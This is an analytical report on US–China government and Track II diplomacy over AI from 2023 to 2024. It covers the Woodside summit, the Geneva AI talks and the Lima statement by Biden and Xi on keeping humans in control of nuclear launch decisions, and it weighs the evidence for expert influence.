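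Five days after the essay appeared, Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing. The initiative called for AI to remain under human control and for countries, especially major ones, to be prudent about its military uses. It also opposed technological barriers, Beijing's term for the American chip controls. Chinese officials had almost certainly been preparing the initiative before the essay came out. It was addressed to all countries and favoured a large role for the United Nations, so it was not an offer of talks with Washington, but it gave Chinese diplomats an approved position to bring to such talks. In early November China also attended the British summit and signed its declaration on AI safety.

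US officials said little about their plans. The prepared remarks in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023), held on 9 November to preview the Woodside meeting, did not mention AI. When a Reuters reporter asked whether fentanyl, AI and detained Americans would come up, an official replied that it was "possible" all three would. The answer is little evidence of how far planning on AI had got, because the official gave the same answer about fentanyl, and cooperation against fentanyl became one of the summit's main results.

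### The report of a nuclear pledge

On 11 November the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, published a much more dramatic forecast. *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, cited two unnamed sources in reporting that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads.

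Many specialists did not believe the reports of a ban. Mark MacCarthy of Brookings told Semafor that both countries had long had autonomous drones and were unlikely to give them up just because AI now controlled some of them. He thought an agreement on nuclear systems was more likely. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense also questioned the word "ban", since neither government had shown any sign of accepting binding limits on military AI. US law arguably prevents a president from making such a commitment without Congress.

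Definitions were also a problem. China tends to count a weapon as "autonomous" only if humans have no oversight of it after launch and cannot shut it off. Almost no weapon a military would want meets that description, so Beijing could have supported a ban under its own definition while giving up very little.

The nuclear half of the report was easier to believe. American policy experts had been pushing for years for a pledge that only humans would direct nuclear weapons. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, called such a pledge the "lowest-hanging fruit". Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, said before the summit that the White House was interested in engaging China on limits to AI in nuclear command and control. But Zhao doubted that either side was ready for a formal agreement.

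The newsletter writer Bill Bishop made the most accurate forecast. Bishop (2023), in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, wrote that he would be "shocked" by a pledge. He had heard that there might be a working group on AI, which Beijing also wanted to use to complain about technology controls. Semafor's sources likewise expected a formal channel with at least some official participation.

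The newspaper's sources may have heard about an American proposal and taken it for an agreed text. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, wrote that the nuclear statement Biden and Xi later made in Lima took "more than a year" to negotiate, which would mean negotiations had begun by the time of Woodside. But in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), he said they took "nearly a year", which would mean they began shortly afterwards. His recollections are too imprecise to establish whether negotiations had begun by the summit.

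The idea of a US–China nuclear pledge was already public almost five months before Hass and Kahl reported that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams agreed on the principle.

### What the summit produced

Biden and Xi made no such pledge on 15 November. The White House summary has one sentence on the AI talks and does not mention nuclear command or autonomous weapons. Biden told reporters that the two countries would "get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues".

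The Chinese side was less specific about the purpose. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported the agreement without describing what the talks would cover. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result a "modest deliverable" and noted that the two governments had not clarified the talks' form or substance. This vagueness probably made agreement easier, because the Americans could expect to discuss the dangers of advanced AI while the Chinese could expect to discuss chips.

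Sullivan and Wang returned to the subject in Bangkok in January 2024. According to the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024), they discussed next steps towards a dialogue, which the American side expected to hold that spring. The Geneva talks followed in May.

The AI talks were one of several new or restored channels. At Woodside the presidents also welcomed a working group on drugs and the return of high-level military communication, and their governments had recently set up groups on economic and financial issues. Both governments were trying to stabilise relations, the Biden administration largely by opening channels on particular subjects. The administration could well have proposed a channel on AI even if no American and Chinese experts had ever met.

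### Did the experts lay the path?

The best-known claim for the influence of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue comes from Hass and Kahl's April 2024 article for Brookings. They wrote that both teams had worked discreetly, partly to "help lay a path" for the two governments to gain confidence in dealing directly with each other. Hass also wrote, in posts that the blog Afternoon Tea For You (2024) reproduces, that the experts had been meeting to "help lay the groundwork" for direct talks.

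Both phrases describe what the experts were trying to do. Hass and Kahl did not claim that either president or any of their advisers acted because of the dialogue. They were writing almost five months after the summit, when it was natural to present the earlier meetings as preparation for it. But the timing fits their account, since the teams had held seven rounds before Sullivan and Wang met in Malta.

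The closest thing to official recognition of the unofficial dialogue came from Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington. When Semafor asked about the coming government channel, he declined to give specifics but said that "think tanks and experts" from both countries had been discussing AI. His answer shows that Chinese officials knew about these discussions and were willing to mention them publicly the day before the summit, though it may also have been a polite way to avoid the question.

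Sullivan's account leaves out the experts. He told PBS that he had a series of high-level meetings with his Chinese counterpart, and that "together we teed up" a proposal for the presidents to order talks on AI risk. In The Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), he added that Xi and Wang seemed convinced, at a conceptual level, that AI required some cooperation, and that they authorised the talks but felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

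Sullivan's 2026 article is modest evidence against the experts' claim. It discusses the Geneva talks, the nuclear statement and Track II dialogue, and calls the dialogue "valuable", but does not suggest that it led to the talks or the statement. However, Sullivan was arguing that unofficial talks are no substitute for official ones, so he had little reason to dwell on their achievements. He also has an obvious interest in the credit, and may not know what persuaded Wang.

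The subject of the official talks is further evidence that governments did not copy the Brookings–Tsinghua model. The presidents endorsed talks on the safety of advanced AI rather than on its use in national security, and the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists no participants from either defence ministry. The private meetings between AI companies and Chinese experts in Geneva were closer in subject to the official talks, but this is weak evidence that they influenced the agenda, because by November 2023 governments around the world were discussing advanced AI in the same terms.

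Experts are therefore unlikely to have started the official dialogue. Washington already wanted to talk, and Sullivan and Wang had a channel to arrange it. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) calls Track II probably the most productive forum for military AI, but attributes the Woodside commitment to months of preparation by representatives of the two countries.

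It is plausible that the experts made agreement somewhat easier. By 2023 Chinese officials could have read several years of reports from the Tsinghua team, and Wang had heard about AI from an American he trusted. Either might have reassured the Chinese government, which in Sullivan's view tends to see American proposals to limit a technology as a trap. A Chinese memo from before Malta that cited the dialogue or Kissinger's visit would make the case much stronger, but none is public. Without one, the evidence shows only that unofficial talks ran alongside the official preparations, with the knowledge of both governments.

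Unofficial access to Chinese leaders continued after the summit. Kissinger died two weeks later, but Allison met Wang on 26 March 2024 and Xi the next day, as Madduri, Nakoulima and Yu reported in the Harvard Crimson. Hass and Kahl published their article the following week to support planning for the government talks, according to Hass. The presidents had already decided that officials would meet, so the experts were by then trying to influence what those officials would discuss in Geneva.

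## What happened at the Geneva talks in May 2024?

American and Chinese officials met for about seven hours in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024 and produced no joint statement. The Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI systems, while the Chinese wanted to discuss American restrictions on technology. The risk of a computer starting a nuclear war probably came up, but there is no sign that the delegations worked on wording for their presidents. The meeting differed greatly from the one Hass and Kahl had recommended less than six weeks earlier, so it is hard to credit the experts with preparing it.

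### Plans for the meeting

In January 2024, Hass and Graham Webster of Stanford University warned in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* that, without common objectives, the governments might create one more forum for the "ritual airing of grievances". The governments still seemed to have few such objectives on 27 April, when CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* reported that they had made little progress in defining what their working group would be.

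Martina and Hunnicutt report in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang Yi agreed to hold the talks when they met in Beijing that same month. Officials must have begun planning earlier, because Hass and Kahl were already expecting the talks when they wrote on 5 April. But the ministers' agreement left only a few weeks to settle an agenda.

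American officials publicly kept expectations low. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* reported that nobody expected any "deliverables". One official told The Washington Post that the Americans were interested in how each side defined risk and safety. *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (Keaten, 2024) reported that American officials also planned to describe the voluntary commitments they had obtained from leading AI companies and the safety tests they required. China's Foreign Ministry said the subjects included the technology's risks and global governance.

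A US official told the South China Morning Post (2024) that policies to protect American technology were "not up for negotiation", which suggests that Washington probably expected the Chinese delegation to raise them. A second official told the newspaper that other countries would take American ideas about AI safety more seriously if they saw Washington engaging with China. Achieving this depended more on holding the meeting than on its outcome.

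### Who attended

Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with two Americans: Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Each side had about nine officials, according to The Japan Times (2024).

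The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese delegation came from six bodies:

- the Foreign Ministry
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning
- the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
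- the office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Wang headed

Neither government listed anyone from its armed forces or defence ministry, and neither listed any companies or outside experts.

Two later analyses blame the outcome on a mismatch between the delegations. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wrote that the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Two months later, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, gave much the same account and added that the discussion drifted into politics and trade as a result. The two accounts are so similar that they may not be independent.

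The lists of agencies only partly support this. Four of the six Chinese bodies make or carry out domestic technology and economic policy. But neither government published names below the chairs, and a science ministry can send someone from its international office instead of an engineer. The American side is also less clear-cut than Singer suggests. Chhabra and Center were national security officials, and the Commerce Department contained both the new US AI Safety Institute, set up to test advanced models, and the bureau that enforced the chip controls. The public record does not show which of the two took part.

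Beijing's choice of chair is more revealing, because Yang's job was managing relations with the United States, not AI policy. The newsletter Geopolitechs concluded at the time that China saw the talks, like those on climate, mainly as part of that relationship, and that AI safety came second.

### The two readouts

The next day, each government published its own readout, or summary, of the meeting. The table compares the White House readout with Geopolitechs' translation of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's.

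| Point | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance and "other issues of mutual concern" |
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American restrictions and pressure on China in AI |
| Global rules | Build consensus that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy | The United Nations should play the leading role |
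| Economic development | AI should benefit developing and developed countries | Both sides described what they were doing to help AI support the economy and society |
| Points of agreement | None stated | AI brings opportunities and risks; both sides will carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |
| Next steps | Keep lines of communication open | More communication with other countries, including the United States |
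| Nuclear weapons or military AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Each government reported its own complaint and left out the other's. The White House reported that the Americans had accused China of misusing AI, and China reported that it had objected to export controls. The Americans did not specify the misuse, which could have been surveillance, hacking, disinformation or military use.

The English version in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) is slightly harsher than the Geopolitechs translation. It describes China as objecting to American "suppression", where Geopolitechs uses "pressure".

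Only the Chinese readout reports any agreement, and the agreement is slight. According to the readout, both sides recognized that AI brings opportunities and risks, which they had already accepted when they signed the declaration at the British summit in November 2023. Geopolitechs introduced its translation of the readout with the words "Very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome."

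### What participants remembered

Four people who attended gave The Times a blunter account in 2026. They said the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI (systems that escape human control) as academic, and the conversation quickly turned to export controls. By this account the Americans had arrived with high hopes, which seems odd after their cautious briefings to reporters. Perhaps they had hoped for a serious technical discussion rather than an agreement.

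The newspaper did not identify the four or give their nationalities. If all of them were American, they had some reason to blame the Chinese side. But the Chinese readout confirms that Yang's delegation objected to the restrictions, and China-US Focus reported the following month that the Chinese had tried to get Washington to reverse its tightening limits on technology and had suggested joint research projects. Joint research would have been hard for the Americans to accept, since the controls were meant to keep advanced AI technology away from China.

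The timing probably made the Chinese complaint sharper. Reuters had recently reported that the United States might extend its controls from chips to AI software, as Manoj Harjani noted in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. Singer wrote that in 2024 the United States rejected a "chips for safety" deal that would have eased the chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He did not say whether China formally offered such a deal in Geneva.

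American officials disagree about why the Chinese showed so little interest in runaway AI. Sullivan thinks the lack of interest was sincere. In his view, extreme risks seemed abstract to China because it was less convinced than the United States that AI would soon match human intelligence, and more interested in using AI in its economy. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that Chinese officials were uninterested in AI that powerful or ignorant of its risks. He pointed out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely.

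Both explanations cast doubt on claims that unofficial dialogue had prepared officials for the talks. If Sullivan is right, the officials who went to Geneva either had not heard the concerns of the Chinese scientists who had helped propose red lines for AI in March, or had not been persuaded by them. If Remler is right, the officials understood the danger but preferred to talk about chips, so further explanation from experts would have made little difference.

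### Did nuclear weapons or military AI come up?

The best evidence that the two sides discussed nuclear risk in Geneva is a report in The Japan Times, published nine days after the meeting. It describes officials from both sides stressing a shared desire to prevent nightmare scenarios "like a computer-triggered nuclear war". It is unclear whether the officials said this to each other or to journalists, and nuclear war may have been the reporters' own example.

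The United States had good reason to raise human control of nuclear weapons at Geneva. It had been pressing China and Russia to ensure that only humans would decide to use such weapons, according to TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024). Earlier in May, a State Department official had publicly urged China to match the commitment the United States made in 2022.

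Other evidence suggests that any discussion was brief. Neither readout mentions nuclear weapons, nor does the account the four participants gave The Times. A week after the meeting, Harjani suggested human control over nuclear weapons as a subject for future talks, so he evidently did not think the delegations had dealt with it.

MacCarthy and Schonander go much further than anyone else, writing that the meeting "focused on AI military applications". This is probably wrong, because the defence ministries were absent, both governments described a different agenda, and none of the participants quoted in the press has described such a focus. A passing reference to military AI is quite possible, perhaps as part of the American complaint about misuse.

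Someone therefore probably mentioned nuclear risk in general terms, but the delegations probably did not negotiate over it. Officials may have kept the nuclear question out of the Geneva talks because they were already handling it elsewhere. By either of Sullivan's estimates, negotiations over the Lima statement had begun before Geneva. His dates are imprecise (he told PBS that the Geneva session took place in the summer), but he would have to be off by about half a year to change the order.

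ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* offers some support for this by referring to a working group on nuclear command and control that the two governments launched in 2024. Neither Geneva readout mentions such a group. If it existed, it was probably separate from the talks that Yang, Chhabra and Center led.

### The agenda the experts had proposed

In their April article, Hass and Kahl put military AI first. They wanted officials to discuss how human oversight could prevent a conflict from escalating by accident. They also suggested discussing threats to both countries, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, dams and power grids, or the use of AI to develop dangerous pathogens.

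Their longest list of questions concerned synthetic media, such as fake videos. They asked how governments should label AI-generated material, and which channel one government should use to explain itself when a fake video made in its country spreads in the other country.

Little of this is known to have been discussed at the meeting. There is no sign that military AI was a main subject, and nobody has reported a discussion of fake videos or labelling. Cyberattacks and pathogens may have come up, because Singer wrote that the American experts had come to discuss the most extreme risks.

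Even so, the overlap would be very weak evidence of influence. *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* notes that the declaration both countries signed at the British summit already covered cybersecurity, biotechnology and misinformation. An American official drafting an agenda in early 2024 would have thought of all three without reading Hass and Kahl.

Hass and Kahl's article also does not mention the two subjects that the Chinese side pressed, export controls and the role of the United Nations. They may have thought that including export controls would give Beijing an excuse to talk about nothing else. But an official who had prepared only from their list would not have been ready for much of what the Chinese said.

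The American official's question about how each side defined risk and safety more closely resembles the unofficial dialogue, because the same kind of question had led the Brookings and Tsinghua teams to start a glossary. But the six terms the teams had discussed by then were mostly about weapons and did not include "risk" or "safety". The officials and the experts probably ran into the same problem separately.

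The Chinese experts anticipated the meeting better than the Americans did. As Xiao and Zhu had predicted, the talks dealt more with general AI governance than with military AI. They had also thought that consensus might be easier to reach on governing AI in society than on military security. They may simply have judged their government well. But the Tsinghua centre reported to government departments, so they may also have learned from the government what Beijing was planning.

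Without the defence ministries, the talks were cut off from much of the earlier unofficial work on AI in national security. DefenseScoop described the experts' meeting in Thailand, held around the same time, as "well-planned" and deeper than the one in Geneva. The Pentagon had contacts with that group, but it had no listed representative in Geneva to use anything it had learned from them.

### Precedent or failure?

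Observers were fairly positive at the time, mainly because the meeting had happened at all. Harjani argued that it set an important precedent, given the tense relations and the low expectations both governments had set. Chinese experts told Global Times that the meeting was a good sign, but that the United States must give up "technological protectionism". Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said in June that the United States wanted to continue the dialogue, and suggested that the two governments could compare how they align advanced AI systems with human values.

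Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former board member of OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the "real verdict" would be whether the talks continued. The Biden administration never held a second round.

By 2026, assessments of the meeting had become much harsher. Singer wrote that it had failed to deliver meaningful progress. In a Brookings podcast published on 1 July 2026, Hass called it "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said the two sides had therefore arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome.

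Hass was not in either delegation, so he was presumably repeating what others had told him. He was also arguing for better preparation before the Trump administration's planned talks with China, so he had reason to stress how badly the earlier attempt had gone. Still, his verdict fits the readouts and the participants' recollections. It also deserves more weight than his earlier statements about the dialogue's usefulness, because it does not improve the reputation of a group that had set out to help lay the groundwork for official talks.

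Poor preparation may not be the whole explanation, though. Some of what looked like confusion was probably each government pursuing the subject it cared about most. The Americans knew that China objected to the chip controls, and the Chinese could have known from the US announcement that the Americans would not negotiate over them. Better staff work might have produced an agreed agenda, with a fixed time for complaints, but it would not have removed the disagreement.

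The experts' claim to have prepared the official talks therefore holds up only in a weak form. According to a 2024 article in China-US Focus, unofficial dialogues had laid "an important foundation" for direct talks between the governments. The dialogues may have shown that Americans and Chinese could discuss military AI without the conversation breaking down, and nothing in Geneva contradicts that. But the meeting is strong evidence that officials did not arrive with a shared vocabulary, a workable agenda or a clear idea of what the other side wanted.

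The experts' method may have been the most useful thing they had to pass on. Hass's main advice for the next official talks was to align agendas and expectations beforehand, which resembles the exchange of memos that began his own dialogue. His complaint about Geneva suggests that the officials had not done this, although he and other members of the dialogue could have told them how.

The experts' own record is another reason not to read too much into one bad meeting. They needed three rounds and more than a year to publish their first points of agreement. Hass said in the podcast that progress in the dialogue had been "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing, and that people should judge official talks with this in mind. Edelman, his colleague in the dialogue, doubted that such groups could ever have more access than official negotiators and hoped only that they contributed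 better ideas.

The failure in Geneva is much weaker evidence about the nuclear statement. Sullivan and Wang had their own channel, and neither was in Geneva, so the experts' understanding on nuclear weapons could have reached either of them by another route.

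## What did Biden and Xi affirm in Lima, and how was the statement reached?

Biden and Xi met for 90 minutes at Xi's hotel in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Both governments reported that the presidents had recognised the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment is one sentence long, has no legal force, and leaves out most of the ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war. In June, a White House official reportedly said China did not accept the principle. Little is known about how Beijing came to accept it by November.

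### The texts

The presidents issued no joint document. The White House published its readout on the day of the meeting. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) at 08:28 the next morning, Beijing time. The ministry's spokesperson published *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) at 12:04.

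| Clause | White House readout | Chinese readout, 08:28 | Chinese overview, 12:04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier talks on AI | "Candid and constructive" | Same | Same |
| United Nations | Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI | Same | Same |
| AI risk and safety | The leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety | Absent | The leaders affirmed the need to deal with the risks and make AI safer |
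| Cooperation | More international cooperation, and AI for good for all | Same | Same |
| Nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed" the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them | The leaders "stressed" the same need | The leaders "affirmed" the same need |
| Military AI | The leaders stressed the need to weigh the risks and develop it prudently and responsibly | Absent | Nearly the same as the American text |

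The nuclear clause has the same 13 words in all three English texts, which differ only in the verb before it, so officials had almost certainly agreed on the wording beforehand. When a reporter suggested to Sullivan that he had obviously negotiated it ahead of time, he did not disagree. After the Geneva talks, by contrast, each government published its own complaint and left out the other's.

Beijing probably accepted the sentences on AI safety and military AI as well as the nuclear one, because the overview lists all three among the "common understandings" from the meeting. The first Chinese readout includes only the nuclear sentence, but it covered the whole meeting, from Taiwan to trade and Ukraine, and its drafters may have shortened the passage on AI. The Chinese-language report that most people in China would have seen, by the Xinhua reporters Han and Yang, also omits the other two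 sentences.

The Chinese-language report by Han and Yang also differs in putting the nuclear clause at the end of a sentence about AI governance, so it reads as a point about AI. In the White House readout and Beijing's first English text, it is a separate sentence that does not mention AI. Xinhua's English news item *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) added the words "instead of AI". Taken literally, the official sentence applies to any machine that might take the decision, including older automatic systems that nobody would call AI.

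### What kind of commitment it is

Sullivan told reporters that the White House readout would present the text as an agreement, but the readout uses the weaker verb "affirmed". The leaders affirmed a "need" to "maintain" human control, and "maintain" implies that humans already had it. The statement therefore didn't require either government to change anything it was doing.

The statement was political and created no legal duty, so either president's successor could drop it without breaking a treaty. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, noted in *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* that it was not binding and that a formal agreement might never follow. Asked whether Donald Trump, who had won the presidential election 11 days earlier, would carry it out, Sullivan said that the incoming administration had given no assurances about anything.

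Some later descriptions overstate the statement's importance. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a 2026 commentary, conceded that it was brief and non-binding but ranked it above anything the US and China had achieved together on other shared problems in the previous fifteen years. That ranking is hard to accept, because the same White House readout credited China with putting 55 synthetic drugs and precursor chemicals under legal control.

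In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, and Sullivan replied that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He defended the statement on the grounds that "you need to start somewhere" and that, in the long term, it would be dangerous if two countries with large nuclear arsenals and advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field.

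On this account, reaching an agreement mattered at least as much as its content. If the Americans mainly wanted a first point of agreement to build on, it made sense to choose a principle that required no concessions from either side.

### What the wording leaves out

The sentence applies only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not restrict using AI for early warning, advice on targets and options, or transmitting orders. It also does not cover conventional weapons and sensors that could find and destroy the other side's nuclear forces.

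Those weapons and sensors may worry China most. Its mobile missiles and submarines survive by being hard to find. The Washington Times (2024) reported testimony to a congressional commission on China warning that AI could process enough sensor data to track them. Chinese military writings had also stated that AI could weaken the country's nuclear forces in this way. A government that expects to lose its weapons early in a war has a reason to use them quickly or to automate its response. The Lima statement does not forbid either country from building these tracking systems.

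The Lima sentence is narrower than two earlier formulations. In September 2024, at a Seoul summit on military AI, 60 of the roughly 100 countries attending adopted a non-binding document on keeping humans in control of "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. China did not sign it. "All actions" could cover warning, advice and transmission as well as the decision. In June, The Washington Times had described the American aim as a Chinese commitment to keep humans "in the loop" for action related to nuclear command and control. Negotiators may have narrowed the Lima wording to what Beijing would accept, but nobody outside the two governments can check this without the drafts.

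The texts also don't define their terms. "Human control" could mean that a leader understands why the software is recommending a launch, or only that the leader presses the button. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had disagreed about much the same question in their glossaries.

The word "decision" is no clearer. The Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", that can reportedly launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders are dead or incapacitated. If a leader switched on such a system in a crisis and it fired a day later, the Lima wording would support either the argument that a human made the decision by switching it on or the argument that the machine made it by judging that the conditions for firing had been met.

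Neither readout mentions inspections, data exchanges or any other way of checking compliance. Verification would be difficult even if both governments wanted it. In his 2026 article, Sullivan pointed out that missiles and warheads can be counted because they have detectable signatures, whereas counting algorithms, or working out everything one can do, is much harder. An inspector might confirm that a launch console has a key for a human to turn, but couldn't tell from looking at the console how much of the information reaching that person came from software.

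### A launch on a false warning

Suppose that, during a crisis over Taiwan, an AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports that dozens of missiles are heading for the capital. The report is false. The system has misread a routine rocket test that coincided with a radar fault, a combination that was not in its training data. A second program ranks the possible responses and puts an immediate launch first, because waiting could mean losing much of the country's own force. The president has six minutes to decide, and the screen shows 97% confidence that the attack is real. The president consults two advisers and orders a launch, officers authenticate the order, and the crews fire.

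If an AI system's mistake led a person to start a nuclear war, both governments could truthfully say they had kept to the Lima statement, because a person made the decision and no machine had the authority to fire.

The president's approval is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. If, for illustration, the system raised a false alarm once every ten years on average and a real attack came once every thousand years, there would be about 100 false alarms for each real one, so about 99% of alarms would be false. A crisis makes a real attack more likely, which would lower that proportion, but it is hard to judge by how much in six minutes. With 97% showing on the screen, the president would be less inclined to try.

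China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which it reaffirmed in 2024, would not solve the problem, because a Chinese leader who received the same warning would believe that the other side had already fired. The American defence department expected China to keep many of its weapons at higher readiness by 2030, according to Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* (2024). Higher readiness would make a quick launch easier.

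The statement does rule out a system that fires on its own warning without going through the president. Preventing the war in this example would take other measures, such as requiring a second sensor, independent of the AI, to confirm an attack. Advance notice of missile tests would also help, as would a hotline that let the two leaders speak within minutes. The United States had offered China versions of the notice and the hotline in November 2023.

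### The arms control talks that stopped

American and Chinese arms control officials met on 6 November 2023, nine days before the Woodside summit. Liang and Kuramitsu (2024), in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, report that the Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline, and take steps to avoid dangerous encounters in space. Bonnie Jenkins told a Senate committee on 15 May 2024, the day after the Geneva talks, that China had given no substantive response and had declined a second meeting.

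Beijing confirmed this publicly on 17 July, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China had decided to hold off on a new round of talks because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists a $300 million package of aircraft parts and a $360 million package of drones and loitering munitions, both announced that June. A State Department spokesman replied that China's decision undermined strategic stability and that the United States remained open to concrete measures to reduce risk.

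Taiwan was probably not the whole reason. China had already refused a second meeting by mid-May, before the June packages, though Washington had approved other packages in December and February. American preconditions were not the obstacle either. In Kimball and Giacomo's interview *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart repeated in April 2024 that the United States would talk to China and Russia without preconditions.

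Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell offered another explanation in June. He said China avoided any discussion that might suggest it was prepared to limit the growth of its arsenal, which the Pentagon expected to increase from about 500 operational warheads to 1,000 by 2030. But he thought China might be willing to talk about other nuclear issues, including AI.

Campbell's forecast was good, and it helps explain the form of the Lima statement. The statement concerns who decides to use nuclear weapons, so it does not require China to disclose or limit how many it has. Sullivan made the same distinction in Lima, saying that arms control concerns the number and location of weapons, while risk reduction covers practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He classed the statement as risk reduction and did not predict any further steps.

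According to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the November 2023 meeting was still the last one the United States and China had held on nuclear arms control, so the sentence must have gone through some channel other than official arms control talks.

### From refusal to agreement

Sullivan had wanted such a commitment since at least June 2023. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported that he said in a speech that month that the White House would seek a global accord under which AI could never authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the loop. The Woodside summit produced no formal talks on the subject. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes a New York Times report that Biden's aides said Sullivan would instead keep discussing it with Wang Yi. That report is the best evidence for where the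 negotiation took place.

The Geneva talks do not seem to have moved the statement forward. The day before they began, an American spokesperson declined to confirm that nuclear command and control would be a priority there. On 24 June Tarun Chhabra, who had co-chaired the American side, told a conference that autonomous systems should be kept away from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon and that every country should commit to this. The Washington Times reported that he said China did not agree. The newspaper also reported that China had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces at the Geneva talks.

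This conflicts with the Reuters-based account in Dawn, which says the Geneva talks "are not believed to have touched on" nuclear decision-making. The Washington Times does not quote Chhabra on where the refusal happened, so the newspaper may have combined two separate remarks. But Chhabra attended the Geneva talks, and the Reuters wording is cautious. The Americans probably raised human control briefly at Geneva, and the Chinese delegation probably did not accept it.

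Chhabra's remark also shows that the experts' understanding had settled little. He spoke eleven weeks after Hass and Kahl reported that the Chinese team shared the principle. Even if the Chinese experts accepted it as firmly as that report suggested, their government had not yet done so.

Sullivan travelled to Beijing at the end of August, the first visit to China by an American national security adviser in eight years. Over three days, he had 14 hours of meetings with Wang, Xi and General Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. In the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), he said they had discussed work towards another round of talks on AI safety and risk. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) lists AI among the subjects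 he raised with Xi.

Chinese officials also said the two countries had agreed to hold a second round of AI talks. Yang Tao, who had chaired the Chinese side in Geneva, said it would take place "in due course", according to CGTN (2024), a Chinese state broadcaster. None of these accounts mentions human control of nuclear weapons.

The visit was nevertheless an obvious occasion to discuss the sentence. Sullivan met both the diplomat he was supposed to be negotiating it with and Zhang, a general whose institution would have to follow it. He told reporters only about the parts of his meeting with Zhang that concerned Taiwan, the South China Sea and cyber issues. But negotiators often keep quiet about a text until both leaders have approved it, so his silence is weak evidence that the subject did not come up.

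China then declined to sign the Seoul document in September. It may have objected to the nuclear passage, to other parts of the document, or to the setting, so its refusal does not prove that it still opposed the narrower sentence Xi endorsed two months later.

Another possible route was through the five nuclear powers recognised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which meet to discuss their obligations. Observers had called on them to issue a joint statement on human responsibility for nuclear decisions, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). But Russia would have had to agree, and Sullivan later wrote that it had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies.

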